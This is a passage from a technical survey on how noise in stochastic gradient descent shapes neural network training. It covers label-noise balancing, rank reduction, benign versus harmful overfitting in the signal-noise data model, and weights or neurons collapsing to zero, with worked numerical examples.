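A theorem by García Malaxechebarría and colleagues supports using an SDE at large step sizes. They let the number of inputs, d, grow instead of letting the step size go to zero. The loss and the suitably scaled Hessian trace then follow almost the same curve in every run, and an SDE predicts that curve with an error that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d. In simulations, the prediction held even when the steps were too large for training to converge. But the theory assumes that SGD draws a new example at every step, so it does not address which of many exact fits SGD finds when it reuses a small dataset.

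### From lazy to rich training with two full layers

In an ordinary two-layer linear network, unlike a diagonal one, each of the m hidden neurons combines all the inputs. Zhang and colleagues study such a network with a single output, f(x) = a₁(w₁·x) + … + a_m(w_m·x), and train both layers with label noise. Each neuron's incoming weight vector wᵢ starts with a length of about 1, and its outgoing weight aᵢ starts at about 1/√m. In a wide network these sizes are very unequal, like the pair (10, 0.1) in the two-weight model, and the network trains lazily for the same reason.

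The balancing calculation carries over almost unchanged. If ρ is the error on the noisy label, one step changes ‖wᵢ‖² − aᵢ² by

η²ρ²(aᵢ²‖x‖² − (wᵢ·x)²)

While aᵢ is small, the second term usually dominates, so the incoming weights shrink. Label noise keeps ρ away from zero and makes the outgoing weights oscillate, and the size of those oscillations determines how fast the incoming weights shrink.

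Zhang and colleagues count a neuron as lazy while its incoming weights are within 1/√m of their starting values. They prove that, with high probability, all the neurons have left this region by step

384√(log m) / (s²η²√m)

With 10,000 neurons, a step size of 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, this comes to about 470,000 steps. Halving either the step size or the noise would quadruple the number of steps. Under this definition, a neuron with weights of length 1 only has to move by 0.01 to "escape". Wider networks escape sooner partly because their threshold is lower.

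In the second phase, the weights are small and behave as if they had been initialized that way. The neurons turn towards the true coefficient vector, then grow until the network fits the data. In a simulation of the theoretical setting, the neurons' average length first fell, and then their alignment with the true vector rose.

The proofs do not combine the two phases into one guarantee. The second phase begins when every weight vector is shorter than √η, but the escape theorem does not guarantee lengths nearly that small. To show that the neurons can become small, Zhang and colleagues analyse a simplified process in which the outgoing weights jump at random between three fixed values. Even in this process, the average squared length falls only to √η, while the second phase requires a squared length of η. At a step size of 0.01, these values are 0.1 and 0.01. The analysis of the second phase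 also uses plain gradient descent, without the noise.

The theorem also holds only under severe conditions. The network must have many more neurons than inputs, and the true coefficient vector can be no longer than m^(−¼), where m is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that limit is 0.1. The step size must be below 1/C⁹⁶, where C is a "sufficiently large" constant. Even C = 2 gives a limit near 10⁻²⁹, so the figure of 470,000 steps illustrates the formula, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Image classifiers trained with label noise show a similar shift, which a later section covers, but this theorem cannot predict when that shift will happen.

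### Why noise lowers the rank of the weights

When a network has several outputs, the counterpart of sparsity is low rank, meaning that the weight matrices have few independent directions. Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion (2024), in *SGD vs GD*, place the weights of both layers side by side in one matrix Θ, with a row for each hidden neuron and a column for each input and output. They found that noise drives down the determinant of ΘᵀΘ, just as it drives down uₖvₖ in a diagonal network. This determinant is zero exactly when some column of Θ is a linear combination of the others.

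Gradient flow leaves this determinant unchanged. A wide network with random initial weights starts with a positive determinant, so noiseless training can never bring it to zero. Under fresh label noise of variance s², the SDE gives exponential decay:

determinant at time t = initial determinant × exp(−2ηs²kTt)

where k is the number of outputs and T is the total size of the inputs (the trace of XᵀX, after scaling). The weights themselves move randomly, but the determinant follows this fixed curve in every run.

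The cause is again multiplication by pairs of factors such as 1.1 and 0.9. One training step multiplies Θ by a matrix I + ηJ. Because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights, J has non-zero entries only in the blocks that link inputs to outputs. Its non-zero eigenvalues therefore come in pairs, +j and −j. Each pair contributes a factor of (1 + ηj)(1 − ηj) = 1 − η²j² to the determinant of I + ηJ, and this factor is below 1 for small steps. As the step size goes to zero, the total reduction over training vanishes unless noise keeps j large enough.

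A determinant of zero means that at least one direction has collapsed, but it doesn't show how many have. In narrow networks the determinant is zero from the start, so it is uninformative. Varre and colleagues therefore also derive equations for the individual eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared strengths of the directions in the first layer. These equations assume a single output and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance.

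In these equations, eigenvalues repel each other. For any two, the repulsion pushes the larger one up and the smaller one down, and it is stronger the closer they are. The smallest eigenvalue is also multiplied by random factors. If there are p inputs and p hidden neurons, its logarithm has an upward drift of p from the noise, a downward drift of more than p − 1 from repulsion, and a downward drift of 2 from the random multiplication, all in the same units. The net drift is therefore downward, by more than 1 unit. Because the unit changes during training, this does not establish how far the eigenvalue falls. A full solution of the equations remains an open problem.

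In a simulation with five inputs, two outputs and ten hidden neurons, label noise drove the three smallest singular values of the first layer towards zero, while gradient flow left them at about their original size. This made the weights simpler but cannot have improved the predictions much, because 1,000 examples with only five inputs already determined the best linear predictor.

Minibatch noise has a similar but weaker effect. The noise's strength is roughly proportional to the loss, so the determinant shrinks by an amount that depends on the total loss over training, as the effective starting scale does in diagonal networks. If the network can fit the data exactly, the determinant may stop shrinking before it reaches zero. In classification problems that no linear predictor can solve perfectly, the noise persists and drives the determinant to zero.

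Low rank can change the predictions when the data do not determine the predictor. In matrix completion, for example, the task is to fill in a matrix's missing entries, usually on the assumption that the lowest-rank matrix that fits the known entries is correct. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, study this task in networks with at least two hidden layers, where weight decay creates separate local minima of different ranks. GD can get stuck at a minimum whose rank is too high. SGD always has some probability of jumping from such a minimum to one of lower rank, and it cannot jump back. Corlouer and colleagues note that Gaussian noise, unlike SGD, can also carry the weights from a lower rank to a higher one.

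## How the signal-to-noise ratio of inputs decides between learning and memorising

In sparse regression, label noise shrinks the weights on irrelevant inputs. Image classifiers also receive irrelevant inputs, and can fit a training photograph using details of the background instead of the object. Whether label noise helps here depends on how strong the useful part of the input is compared with the rest.

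### Two ways to fit the same data

Theorists study whether a network learns or memorises using the signal-noise data model. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and an input made of two patches, both vectors with d entries. One patch is yμ, where μ is a signal vector that all examples share. The other is ξ, a vector of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each entry, drawn separately for each example and independent of the label. The patches come in random order.

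*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analyses how a small convolutional network learns from such data. The network applies the same filters, each a weight vector w, to both patches. The responses of m filters count towards +1 and those of another m towards −1. Each filter's response is φ(w·yμ) + φ(w·ξ), where the activation function φ is zero for negative inputs. The output f is the average response of the +1 filters minus that of the −1 filters. Each example's loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)).

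A network whose filters respond to μ classifies new examples correctly. If d is larger than the number of training examples n, the network can instead fit every label by responding to each training example's noise patch. Its training loss is just as low, but new examples have new noise patches, so its predictions on them are no better than guesses.

When d is large, the length of a noise patch is close to σ√d. The data SNR is therefore

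SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

### Why n × SNR² compares learning with memorising

Suppose the activation is the squared ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z)², and the initial weights are small. Take a filter that counts towards +1. Let a = w·μ be its alignment with the signal and b = w·ξᵢ its alignment with the noise patch of one training example labelled +1, and let both be positive. While the outputs are near zero, the loss on every example has a slope of about ½ in size. The derivative of φ is 2z, so one step of full-batch GD changes the two alignments by

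change in a = (η/nm) × (n/2) × ½ × 2a × ‖μ‖² = (η/m) × (‖μ‖²/2) × a

change in b = (η/nm) × ½ × 2b × ‖ξᵢ‖² ≈ (η/m) × (σ²d/n) × b

The factor n/2 in the first line is there because every example labelled +1 contains the same signal and pushes the filter in the same direction. Only one example contains the patch ξᵢ. The other noise patches hardly affect b, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Apart from the ½, the ratio of the two growth rates is

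‖μ‖² / (σ²d/n) = n × SNR²

For example, let n = 100, d = 20,000, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 5. The rates are then proportional to 25 for the signal and 200 for memorisation, and n × SNR² is 0.125. Both alignments grow exponentially, so the gap widens quickly. With the factor of ½ restored, alignment with the signal grows only about 1.5-fold in the time that memorisation grows a thousandfold. Once the network fits the labels using the memorised patches, the slope of the loss approaches zero and alignment with the signal stops growing too. The two rates would be equal with a signal of norm 14, or with 800 examples.

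### Harmless and harmful overfitting

Earlier papers used thresholds of this kind to separate benign overfitting, in which a network fits its training data perfectly and still predicts well, from harmful overfitting. Cao and colleagues studied activations of the form max(0, z)^q with q above 2, where the outcome depends on n × SNR^q. If this quantity is well above 1, the network learns the signal, and both its training loss and its test loss become small. If it is well below 1, only the training loss becomes small.

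The power q changes how much the initial weights matter. With a higher power, a response that starts out larger also grows proportionally faster. A random filter responds more strongly to a noise patch than to the signal, by a factor of about 1/SNR, so each extra power multiplies the advantage of memorisation by about 1/SNR.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, analysed the plain ReLU, max(0, z), and gave a fraction p of the examples wrong labels that stay fixed. When n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than σ⁴d, the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, yet its test error is close to p, the lowest possible because a fraction p of the test labels are also wrong. When n‖μ‖⁴ is much smaller than σ⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

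| Activation | Quantity that must be large for good predictions | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, z) | n‖μ‖⁴ / (σ⁴d) | 3.1 |
| max(0, z)² | n × SNR² | 0.125 |
| max(0, z)³ | n × SNR³ | 0.0044 |

The same data can therefore fall on different sides of the threshold for different activations. The theorems leave the constants unspecified, however, so a value of 3.1 does not guarantee which side the data falls on. The plain ReLU does better because its responses grow at a steady speed instead of exponentially. By the time the response to each training noise patch reaches 1, the response to the signal has reached roughly n × SNR², or 0.125. A new noise patch barely resembles the memorised ones, so it produces a random response of only about √(n/d), or 0.07. The response to the signal is weaker than the responses to the memorised patches, but it is larger than this random response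 and can still determine the prediction on a new example.

### Flipping labels at every step

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, asked whether fresh label noise can help a squared-ReLU network generalise when n × SNR² is small. The original training labels are all correct. At each step of full-batch GD, the algorithm flips each label independently with probability p, computes the gradient and then discards the flips. This takes no more computation than ordinary GD. The flips lower the gradient SNR but leave the data SNR unchanged.

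Their theorems compare the algorithm with standard GD under the same assumptions:

- The data SNR is at most about 1/√n, and d is at least about n².
- The numbers of filters and examples exceed some power of log d.
- The step size is at most about 1/(σ²d), and the initial weights lie in a specified range of small sizes.
- The flip rate p lies between C(log d)/√(mn) and 1/C, for a sufficiently large constant C. Below this range the number of flips is too erratic for the proof, and above it the flips could drown out the signal.

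Under these conditions, standard GD brings the training loss below any chosen target, but its test error is at least 0.24, where guessing would give 0.5. With label flips, the training loss stays at a constant level, and after enough steps the test error is at most

2 × e^(−Cd/n²)

for some other positive constant C. Both results hold with probability at least 1 − d^(−¼), which is about 92% for d = 20,000. The error bound vanishes only if d grows faster than n². In the example, d/n² is 2, so the bound is below 1 only if C is above 0.35. It also gets worse as n increases with d fixed, since a network that has partly memorised more patches responds more to a new one.

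In a simulation with 200 examples, d = 2,000 and 20 filters of each sign, standard GD drove the training loss almost to zero but predicted poorly. With labels flipped at a rate of 0.1, the training loss oscillated around 0.5 while the test accuracy steadily improved. In this setup n × SNR² was 1.6, but with the ½ included the growth rates were 2 for the signal and 2.5 for memorisation, so memorisation was slightly faster. Huang and colleagues also varied the SNR from 0.03 to 0.10 and the number of examples from 100 to 700, and label flips gave perfect test accuracy over a wider range than standard GD. Flip rates of 0.3 and 0.4 also helped, as did multiplying the labels by Gaussian random numbers. The pattern was the same in a three-layer ReLU network and in VGG-16, a much larger image classifier covered in a later section.

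### How flips cap memorisation while the signal grows

Suppose the network has memorised one example, so that its output favours the correct label by f. A step with the correct label strengthens the memorised response in proportion to 1/(1 + e^f), and a step with the flipped label weakens it in proportion to 1/(1 + e^(−f)). With a flip probability of p = 0.1 and f = log 9, or about 2.2, these factors are 0.1 and 0.9. On average, nine steps in ten use the correct label, and together they strengthen the response as much as the one flipped step weakens it, so memorisation stops growing. In general it stops at f = log((1 − p)/p), the same finite target that label flips set in the theory of flat minima.

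The response to the signal depends on the same errors, so an exact balance would stop its growth too. Label smoothing produces such a balance by training on a fixed mixture in which each example counts as a fraction 1 − p of the correct label and a fraction p of the wrong one. Huang and colleagues point out that label smoothing and random flips have the same average gradient at any given weights, but that their training dynamics can still differ. Smoothing involves no randomness, so the weights stop changing once memorisation has brought every output to 2.2. In the example with n × SNR² = 0.125, the response to the signal has hardly grown by then.

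Random label flips keep training from converging. Each step multiplies the memorised response to a patch by a random factor, and, as in sparse regression, equal percentage rises and falls shrink it. The response stays steady only if updates from correct labels slightly outweigh those from flipped labels on average, so the outputs settle a little below 2.2. The signal gets the same slight average push, but from about n/2 examples at once. Their flips largely cancel, so random multiplication shrinks the signal very little and it keeps growing.

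Huang and colleagues accordingly divide training into two stages. In the first, the signal and memorisation both grow exponentially, and memorisation reaches a constant size while the signal is still small. In the second, the signal grows until it is large enough to decide predictions, while memorisation fluctuates within a constant range. They establish this range with a supermartingale argument, a way of bounding a random process that does not grow on average.

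Label-noise GD therefore takes longer to reach a low test error than standard GD takes to reach a low training loss, because learning the signal is slower than memorising. According to the theorems, the ratio of these two times is about n × SNR² for a suitable choice of target loss. In the example, label-noise GD would need about eight times as many steps, ignoring constants.

That estimate of the delay looks too optimistic for small steps. It requires the signal to keep growing at close to its original rate after memorisation has levelled off. But the average pull that remains at that point comes from random multiplication, and the calculation above puts it at about

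(ησ²d/nm) × p(1 − p)

For the example with 20 filters of each sign, p = 0.1 and a step size of 1/(σ²d), the pull is about 0.00005, compared with 0.4 at the start of training, so the signal would grow nearly 9,000 times more slowly. The simulation used a step size of 0.5, which is 250 times 1/(σ²d) for its data, so random multiplication had a much larger effect. The experiments are therefore better evidence that flips help at large step sizes than for the theorem's claim about small ones.

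### Other kinds of perturbation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) suppresses memorisation in a different way. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses SAM on the same kind of data with a plain ReLU network. If a filter responds to the noise patch of an example in the current batch and so helps to fit its label, moving the weights makes that response negative. The ReLU then outputs zero, so the gradient for that patch is zero and the filter does not memorise it. This explanation doesn't involve the Hessian, which is of limited use for a network whose gradient jumps whenever a ReLU switches on or off.

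For SGD, Chen and colleagues found essentially the same threshold as Kou and colleagues. With two patches per example and a fixed number of examples, the signal's norm must therefore grow like d^(¼). If training starts with SAM and ends with SGD, the norm only has to exceed a multiple of σ, up to logarithmic factors, however large d is.

Huang and colleagues note that their theorem has no such minimum for the signal, and that SAM needs two gradient computations per step. However, Chen and colleagues used a plain ReLU and allowed a small fraction of fixed wrong labels, while Huang and colleagues used a squared ReLU and correct labels. Because of these differences, the theorems don't show which method would do better on the same network and data.

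Adding Gaussian noise to the gradient does not have the same benefit. Developers do this in differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, studied private training in the signal-noise model with activations of power q above 2. To learn the signal, both n × SNR^q and n × SNR × ε must be large enough, where ε is the privacy budget. A smaller budget means more noise. When the second condition is stricter, halving the budget doubles the SNR the network needs. Unless the budget is very small, a network that memorises noise patches in non-private training also memorises them in private training. As in sparse regression, noise of a fixed size lacks the shrinking effect of random multiplication.

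### Wrong labels that never change

Fixed label noise lacks the property that makes flips useful, because a network can memorise it. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a plain ReLU network trained with full-batch GD when n × SNR² is of constant order. Each training label is wrong with a fixed probability below ½.

On a correctly labelled example, the responses to the signal and the noise patch both push the network towards the given label. On a mislabelled example, they oppose each other, and the network assigns the true label until the response to the noise patch is larger. Early in training, the loss has a similar slope on every example, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction in which the response to the signal grows. If n × SNR² is large enough, this response stays larger than the response to the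 noise patch during this stage. Han and colleagues prove that the network then fits every correct label and assigns every mislabelled example to its true class.

Later, the correctly labelled examples have a low loss and their gradients shrink. The mislabelled examples still have a high loss, and their gradients now strengthen the responses to their noise patches and weaken the response to the signal. The training loss eventually falls below any chosen target, and by then the network has memorised a constant fraction of the wrong labels. If n × SNR² were far below 1, the network would memorise noise faster than it learned the signal from the beginning, and it would fit correct and wrong labels at almost the same time.

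They also prove that the final test error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates, which is 10% if a fifth of the labels in each class are wrong. This bound depends on an unusual test set, in which each example contains a noise patch from the training set with new noise added. The reused patches imitate backgrounds that recur in real images, and they allow a memorised wrong label to carry over to a test example. If the noise patches were entirely new, such data would be well on the harmless side of the threshold of Kou and colleagues, because n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) is of order d/n when n × SNR² is constant. The test-error bound requires a slightly weaker signal than this. In this model, then, memorising fixed wrong labels is harmful mainly when the memorised details reappear in new data.

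The analysis of the first stage supports two common remedies for mislabelled data: early stopping and discarding examples with high loss. If training stops at the end of this stage, the test error is at most e^(−d/(C′n)) for some constant C′. At that point, the loss is at most log 2 (about 0.69) on every correctly labelled example and at least log 2 on every mislabelled one, so a practitioner could remove the mislabelled examples by discarding those with high loss. The theorem doesn't give the stopping time in advance, so Han and colleagues recommend stopping when validation accuracy is highest.

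In a simulation with n × SNR² equal to 20 and a tenth of the labels wrong, accuracy on the wrong labels first fell to zero and then rose, as the theory predicts. A VGG image classifier trained to tell aeroplanes from cars with a fifth of its labels flipped behaved similarly. It eventually fitted every wrong label, and its test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on clean labels.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that this order of events also occurs in a linear classifier, so it does not require a convolutional network. The cause is again that the gradients from correct labels dominate first and then fade. But the order is not universal. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113 with some of the answers wrong. In the first stage of full-batch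 training, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones. The result held for several optimisers, and a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly.

Liu and Lu suggest that wrong labels can receive a larger gradient per example early in training. The signal-noise model cannot reproduce this, because its signal makes correct labels easier to fit and wrong ones harder. At best, the network fits wrong labels as fast as correct ones. The experiments also show that a network can learn a rule and memorise exceptions at the same time. With 80% of the labels wrong, the trained networks appeared to have failed, but when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, test accuracy was almost perfect.

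### Limits on transfer to real data

The most restrictive assumption is high dimension. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks requires far more dimensions than data points, and that a fixed dimension is often more realistic. The MNIST digit dataset has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A dimension of n², where n is the number of training images, would mean 3.6 billion pixels per image.

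Some conditions are stricter still. For cubic activations, Cao and colleagues need d to be at least about m⁴n⁴, which is a trillion for 100 examples and 10 filters of each sign. In the theorems of Huang and colleagues, the permitted range for the initial weights is empty unless d is at least about (n‖μ‖/σ)⁸, which is about 4 × 10²¹ for the example in this section. Their simulations showed the benefit of label flips at d = 2,000, so the benefit evidently does not depend on these conditions, but the theorems do not guarantee it when the conditions fail.

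The data model also makes learning unusually simple. One fixed vector identifies the class in every example, whereas dogs in photographs vary in shape, colour and position. The noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction orthogonal to the signal, so the noise patches of different examples have almost nothing in common. The second layer stays fixed during training, which rules out the balancing between layers described earlier. Han and colleagues also note that their wrong labels are random, while people who label images tend to make mistakes on ambiguous ones.

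Real backgrounds can also predict the label. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network that learns to recognise grass will classify many new photographs of cows correctly but fail on a cow at the beach. In this model's terms, grass is neither signal nor noise, because it recurs across examples and correlates with the label without determining it. Label flips probably would not suppress the learning of grass, because their effect on a pattern that many examples share largely averages out.

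## When gradient noise drives weights to zero

The random multiplication that removes irrelevant inputs in sparse regression can also remove a weight the model needs if that weight's gradient is noisy enough.

### The threshold for growth

Take the model f = w²x with the loss ½(f − y)². The gradient is 2wx(w²x − y). Close to w = 0 the w² term is negligible, so one step of SGD gives

w′ = w(1 + 2ηc)

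where c is the average of xy over the batch. Let xy have mean m and variance V over single examples, so that c has mean m and variance V/B. For small steps, log(1 + 2ηc) is about 2ηc − 2η²c². Leaving out a small term in m², the average change in log w per step is

2η(m − ηV/B)

The weight therefore grows in a typical run only if m is greater than ηV/B.

Suppose the input is always 1 and the label is 2.1 or −1.9 with equal probability, so that m = 0.1 and V = 4. With a step size of 0.05 and a batch of one, ηV/B is 0.2, which is above m. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.21 or 0.81. One step of each kind multiplies it by 0.98, so a typical weight shrinks by about 1% per step, and by about 23,000-fold in 1,000 steps. With a batch of four, ηV/B is 0.05, which is below m, so the weight typically grows by about 0.5% per step. Full-batch GD would make it grow by 1% per step.

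Label noise, acting as a Lasso penalty, sets a coefficient to zero at this same point. Here the coefficient's true value is 0.1, so setting it to zero makes the predictions worse.

A smaller step size avoids the collapse, but learning can still be slow. The growth rate is highest at half the threshold step size, where it equals Bm²/(2V). Near w = 0, the average gradient and its noise are both proportional to w, so the gradient SNR is Bm²/V regardless of w. The fastest possible growth per step is therefore half the gradient SNR. In the example, this is 0.00125 with a batch of one, so the weight needs at least 800 steps to grow by a factor of e.

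*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves an exact version for a single weight whose loss is ½hw², where the curvature h varies from batch to batch. With step size η, SGD converges to w = 0 if the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative, even when w = 0 is a local maximum of the full loss. For example, suppose h is 1 or −2 with equal probability, so the average curvature is −½ and w = 0 is a local maximum. With η = 1, each step multiplies the weight by 0 or 3. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 still has a non-zero weight, but that weight has grown by a factor of 59,049, so the average over all runs is about 58 times the starting value.

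In this example, SGD escapes from zero if the step size is below 0.5 and gets trapped there if the step size is between 0.5 and about 1.28. Above that range, it escapes again, but only because the steps are too large for stable training. Earlier proofs that SGD escapes such points assume that the gradient noise is bounded and doesn't vanish at the point itself, but here the noise vanishes as w approaches zero.

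### Where the weights settle

The threshold shows whether a weight survives but not what value it takes. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin and colleagues derive the full stationary distribution, the long-run distribution of the weights under the SDE. For the model f = uwx with loss (f − y)², noise makes |u| and |w| equal, which leaves only the product uw to solve for. Near zero, its probability density is proportional to

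(uw)^(T_c/(2T) − 3/2), where T = η/B and T_c = m/V

When T reaches T_c, the same threshold as before, the integral of this density becomes infinite and the whole distribution collapses to zero. The shape also changes at T_c/3. Below T_c/3, the density at zero is zero. Between T_c/3 and T_c, it is infinite at zero, although the average of uw is still positive.

The table applies the formula to Gaussian inputs with variance 1 and labels equal to 0.1x plus noise of variance 4. The step size is 0.05, and the correct value of uw is 0.1.

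| Batch size | η/B | Most likely uw | Average uw | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.0063 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.0016 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.03 |

With a batch of four, the weights have not collapsed, but zero is still their most likely value and their average is half the correct value. As the batch gets smaller, the spread of the weights first grows and then disappears, so noise may have driven a weight that hardly fluctuates to zero. Weight decay of strength γ makes collapse more likely because it lowers T_c to (m − γ)/V.

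Whether the weights collapse to zero depends on the model's depth. Linear regression, f = vx, does not collapse at any step size, because its gradient does not contain the weight as a factor. More noise only thickens the tails of the weight's distribution, until the expected loss becomes infinite.

A model with three weights in a chain has no sharp threshold either. Its gradient contains the product of two weights, so when all three have size w, the growth rate from the signal is proportional to w and the penalty from noise is proportional to w². The growth rate is therefore always larger than the penalty when the weights are close enough to zero, but the weights can still spend most of their time at tiny values. At twice the two-layer threshold, the most likely product of the three weights is near 0.0006, according to the formula. For very deep models whose width is much smaller than their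 depth, Ziyin and colleagues again predict a complete collapse to zero.

### Saddle points that hold SGD

Gradient noise usually pushes SGD away from a saddle point. At some saddle points, however, the gradient is zero for every example, so there is no noise to push SGD away. In *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that networks with small initial weights start near such a saddle point, because every example's gradient is zero when all the weights are zero.

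They call a point probabilistically stable if the chance of finding the weights farther from it than any given distance falls to zero over time. The average weights cannot reveal this kind of stability, because near a saddle point they follow GD, which moves away. The right measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run growth rate of the logarithm of the distance. The saddle attracts SGD when this exponent is negative. In one dimension and for small steps, that happens when

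η > −2 × (average of h) / (average of h²)

where h is again the curvature on a random batch. Ziyin and colleagues interpret the right-hand side as a signal-to-noise ratio. It is not the same ratio as the gradient SNR. In the model f = w²x, the weight collapses when the gradient SNR is below ηm. That limit is 0.005 in the first example, where the gradient SNR is 0.0025 with a batch of one and 0.01 with a batch of four. The boundary depends on the step size, so no single value of the gradient SNR marks it.

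The two-weight model f = uwx shows what can happen on each side of the boundary. With the loss ½(f − y)², a gradient step near u = w = 0 multiplies u + w by 1 + ηc and u − w by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c is the batch average of xy. If x and y are positively correlated, the model learns correctly when u + w grows and u − w shrinks. Suppose the batch size is one and xy is 1 or −0.8 with equal probability.

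| Step size | u + w | u − w | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | grows | shrinks | learns the right sign |
| 0.25 to 1.46 | shrinks | shrinks | collapses to zero |
| 1.46 to 1.71 | shrinks | grows | learns the wrong sign |
| Above 1.71 | grows | grows | becomes unstable |

In simulations with Gaussian data, the range of step sizes that led to the wrong sign seemed to disappear as the dataset grew.

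Larger steps don't always move SGD from sharp minima to flat ones. In another small experiment, Ziyin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden neuron on 100 examples whose labels were mostly noise. The loss had a sharp minimum, a flatter minimum and a saddle point at zero. Predictions were best at the sharp minimum, slightly worse at the saddle point and much worse at the flatter minimum. As the step size increased, SGD moved from either minimum to the saddle point and then, at still larger steps, diverged. Noise therefore made predictions slightly worse when SGD started at the sharp minimum and better when it started at the flatter one.

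The theory also predicted where collapse would begin in wider two-layer networks with 200 inputs and 200 outputs. When those networks collapsed, the second layer's weights lost rank. Training with Adam produced a similar boundary for collapse.

For a larger test, Ziyin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They used 100,000 steps, a batch size of 32 and fresh label noise. The rank of the network's internal representation again changed abruptly as the noise and step size varied, and larger batches helped the network escape from low rank. When the label noise was strong, test accuracy was highest close to the boundary. Ziyin and colleagues' claim that this is direct evidence that SGD noise regularises the network is too strong, because changing the step size also changes how far and how fast the network learns.

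Wrong labels that stayed fixed gave a similar boundary. But with many wrong labels and small steps, the network kept its full rank and still did no better than guessing, so avoiding collapse does not guarantee learning.

### Dead and duplicate neurons

In a wide network, noise may eliminate whole neurons. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, study invariant sets, which are sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once it is inside, whatever the batches or step size. Two kinds occur in most networks:

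- **Dead neurons.** All of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, and so is its bias. Its output is then zero for common activation functions, so its outgoing weights have no gradient. Its incoming weights have none either, because their gradient passes through the outgoing weights.
- **Duplicate neurons.** Two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming weights, outgoing weights and biases. They receive identical gradients and stay identical.

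A layer of 512 neurons has 512 sets of the first kind and 130,816 of the second, one for each pair of neurons. Each set corresponds to a network with one fewer distinct neuron.

Starting inside one of these sets is unlikely, so what matters is whether noise attracts SGD to them from nearby. In one dimension, Chen and colleagues prove that an invariant point at zero is attractive when

L″ + (η/4B)·C″ > 0

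Here L″ is the curvature of the loss at the point, and C″ is the second derivative of the single-example gradient variance at the same point. The variance is zero at the point, so C″ measures how quickly the variance grows with distance from it. A large enough C″ makes the point attractive even if moving away from it lowers the loss. For f = w²x, L″ is −2m and C″ is 8V, which gives the earlier threshold.

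With more dimensions, noise may attract the weights along some directions and repel them along others. Chen and colleagues therefore give only a sufficient condition for this case, and they derive it for the SDE rather than for SGD's discrete steps.

To look for collapse in practice, the researchers trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative, because ReLU's rescaling symmetry might create larger invariant sets. After 100,000 steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, several layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons. When the researchers grouped the neurons by their incoming weights alone, the outgoing weights fell into the same groups, as the theory of duplicate neurons predicts.

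They then counted the independent neurons in each layer. They treated a neuron as dead if its weights were below 10% of the largest norm in the layer, and two neurons as identical if the distance between them was within 10% of their norms. Larger step sizes usually left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent neurons dropped sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, which suggests that collapse removed spare capacity. Changing the batch size had complicated effects, whereas smaller batches would have consistently reduced the count if collapse depended only on η/B. The simple threshold therefore leaves out something important in these networks.

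### Why a long phase at a large step size might help

Practitioners often train with a large step size long after the loss has stopped improving, then reduce it. Chen and colleagues explain the benefit with a two-layer linear network, the student, that learns from the noisy outputs of another linear network, the teacher. Under strong assumptions about the initial weights and the shape of the noise, each independent component of the data (a singular value of the input–output covariance) evolves separately. A component of strength s collapses if

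s < ηζ²/2

where ζ² is the variance of the gradient noise. While the student's version of the component is small, its logarithm changes at an average rate of 2s − ηζ² per unit of time, and one step takes η units.

Suppose s = 0.1, ζ² = 4 and η = 0.1. The component shrinks by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, in 500 steps. If the step size then falls to 0.01, the component starts to grow again, but it takes about 6,250 steps to return to its original size. Doubling the length of the first phase doubles this delay. A component of strength 1 survives the first phase and stays ahead of the weak one. If weak components mostly reflect noise in the teacher's outputs, the student predicts better without them, as it did in simulations.

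In the image classifiers, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000 at a step size of 0.1. Chen and colleagues cut the step size to 0.01 at various later times and averaged the results over eight runs. When the cut came later, the networks had fewer independent neurons at that point and reached higher final test accuracy. Both results fit the explanation. But a later cut also means more training at the large step size, which could improve accuracy in other ways. To isolate the effect of collapse, an experiment would have to revive the dead and duplicate neurons just before the cut and leave everything else unchanged.

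### Noise need not change the order of learning

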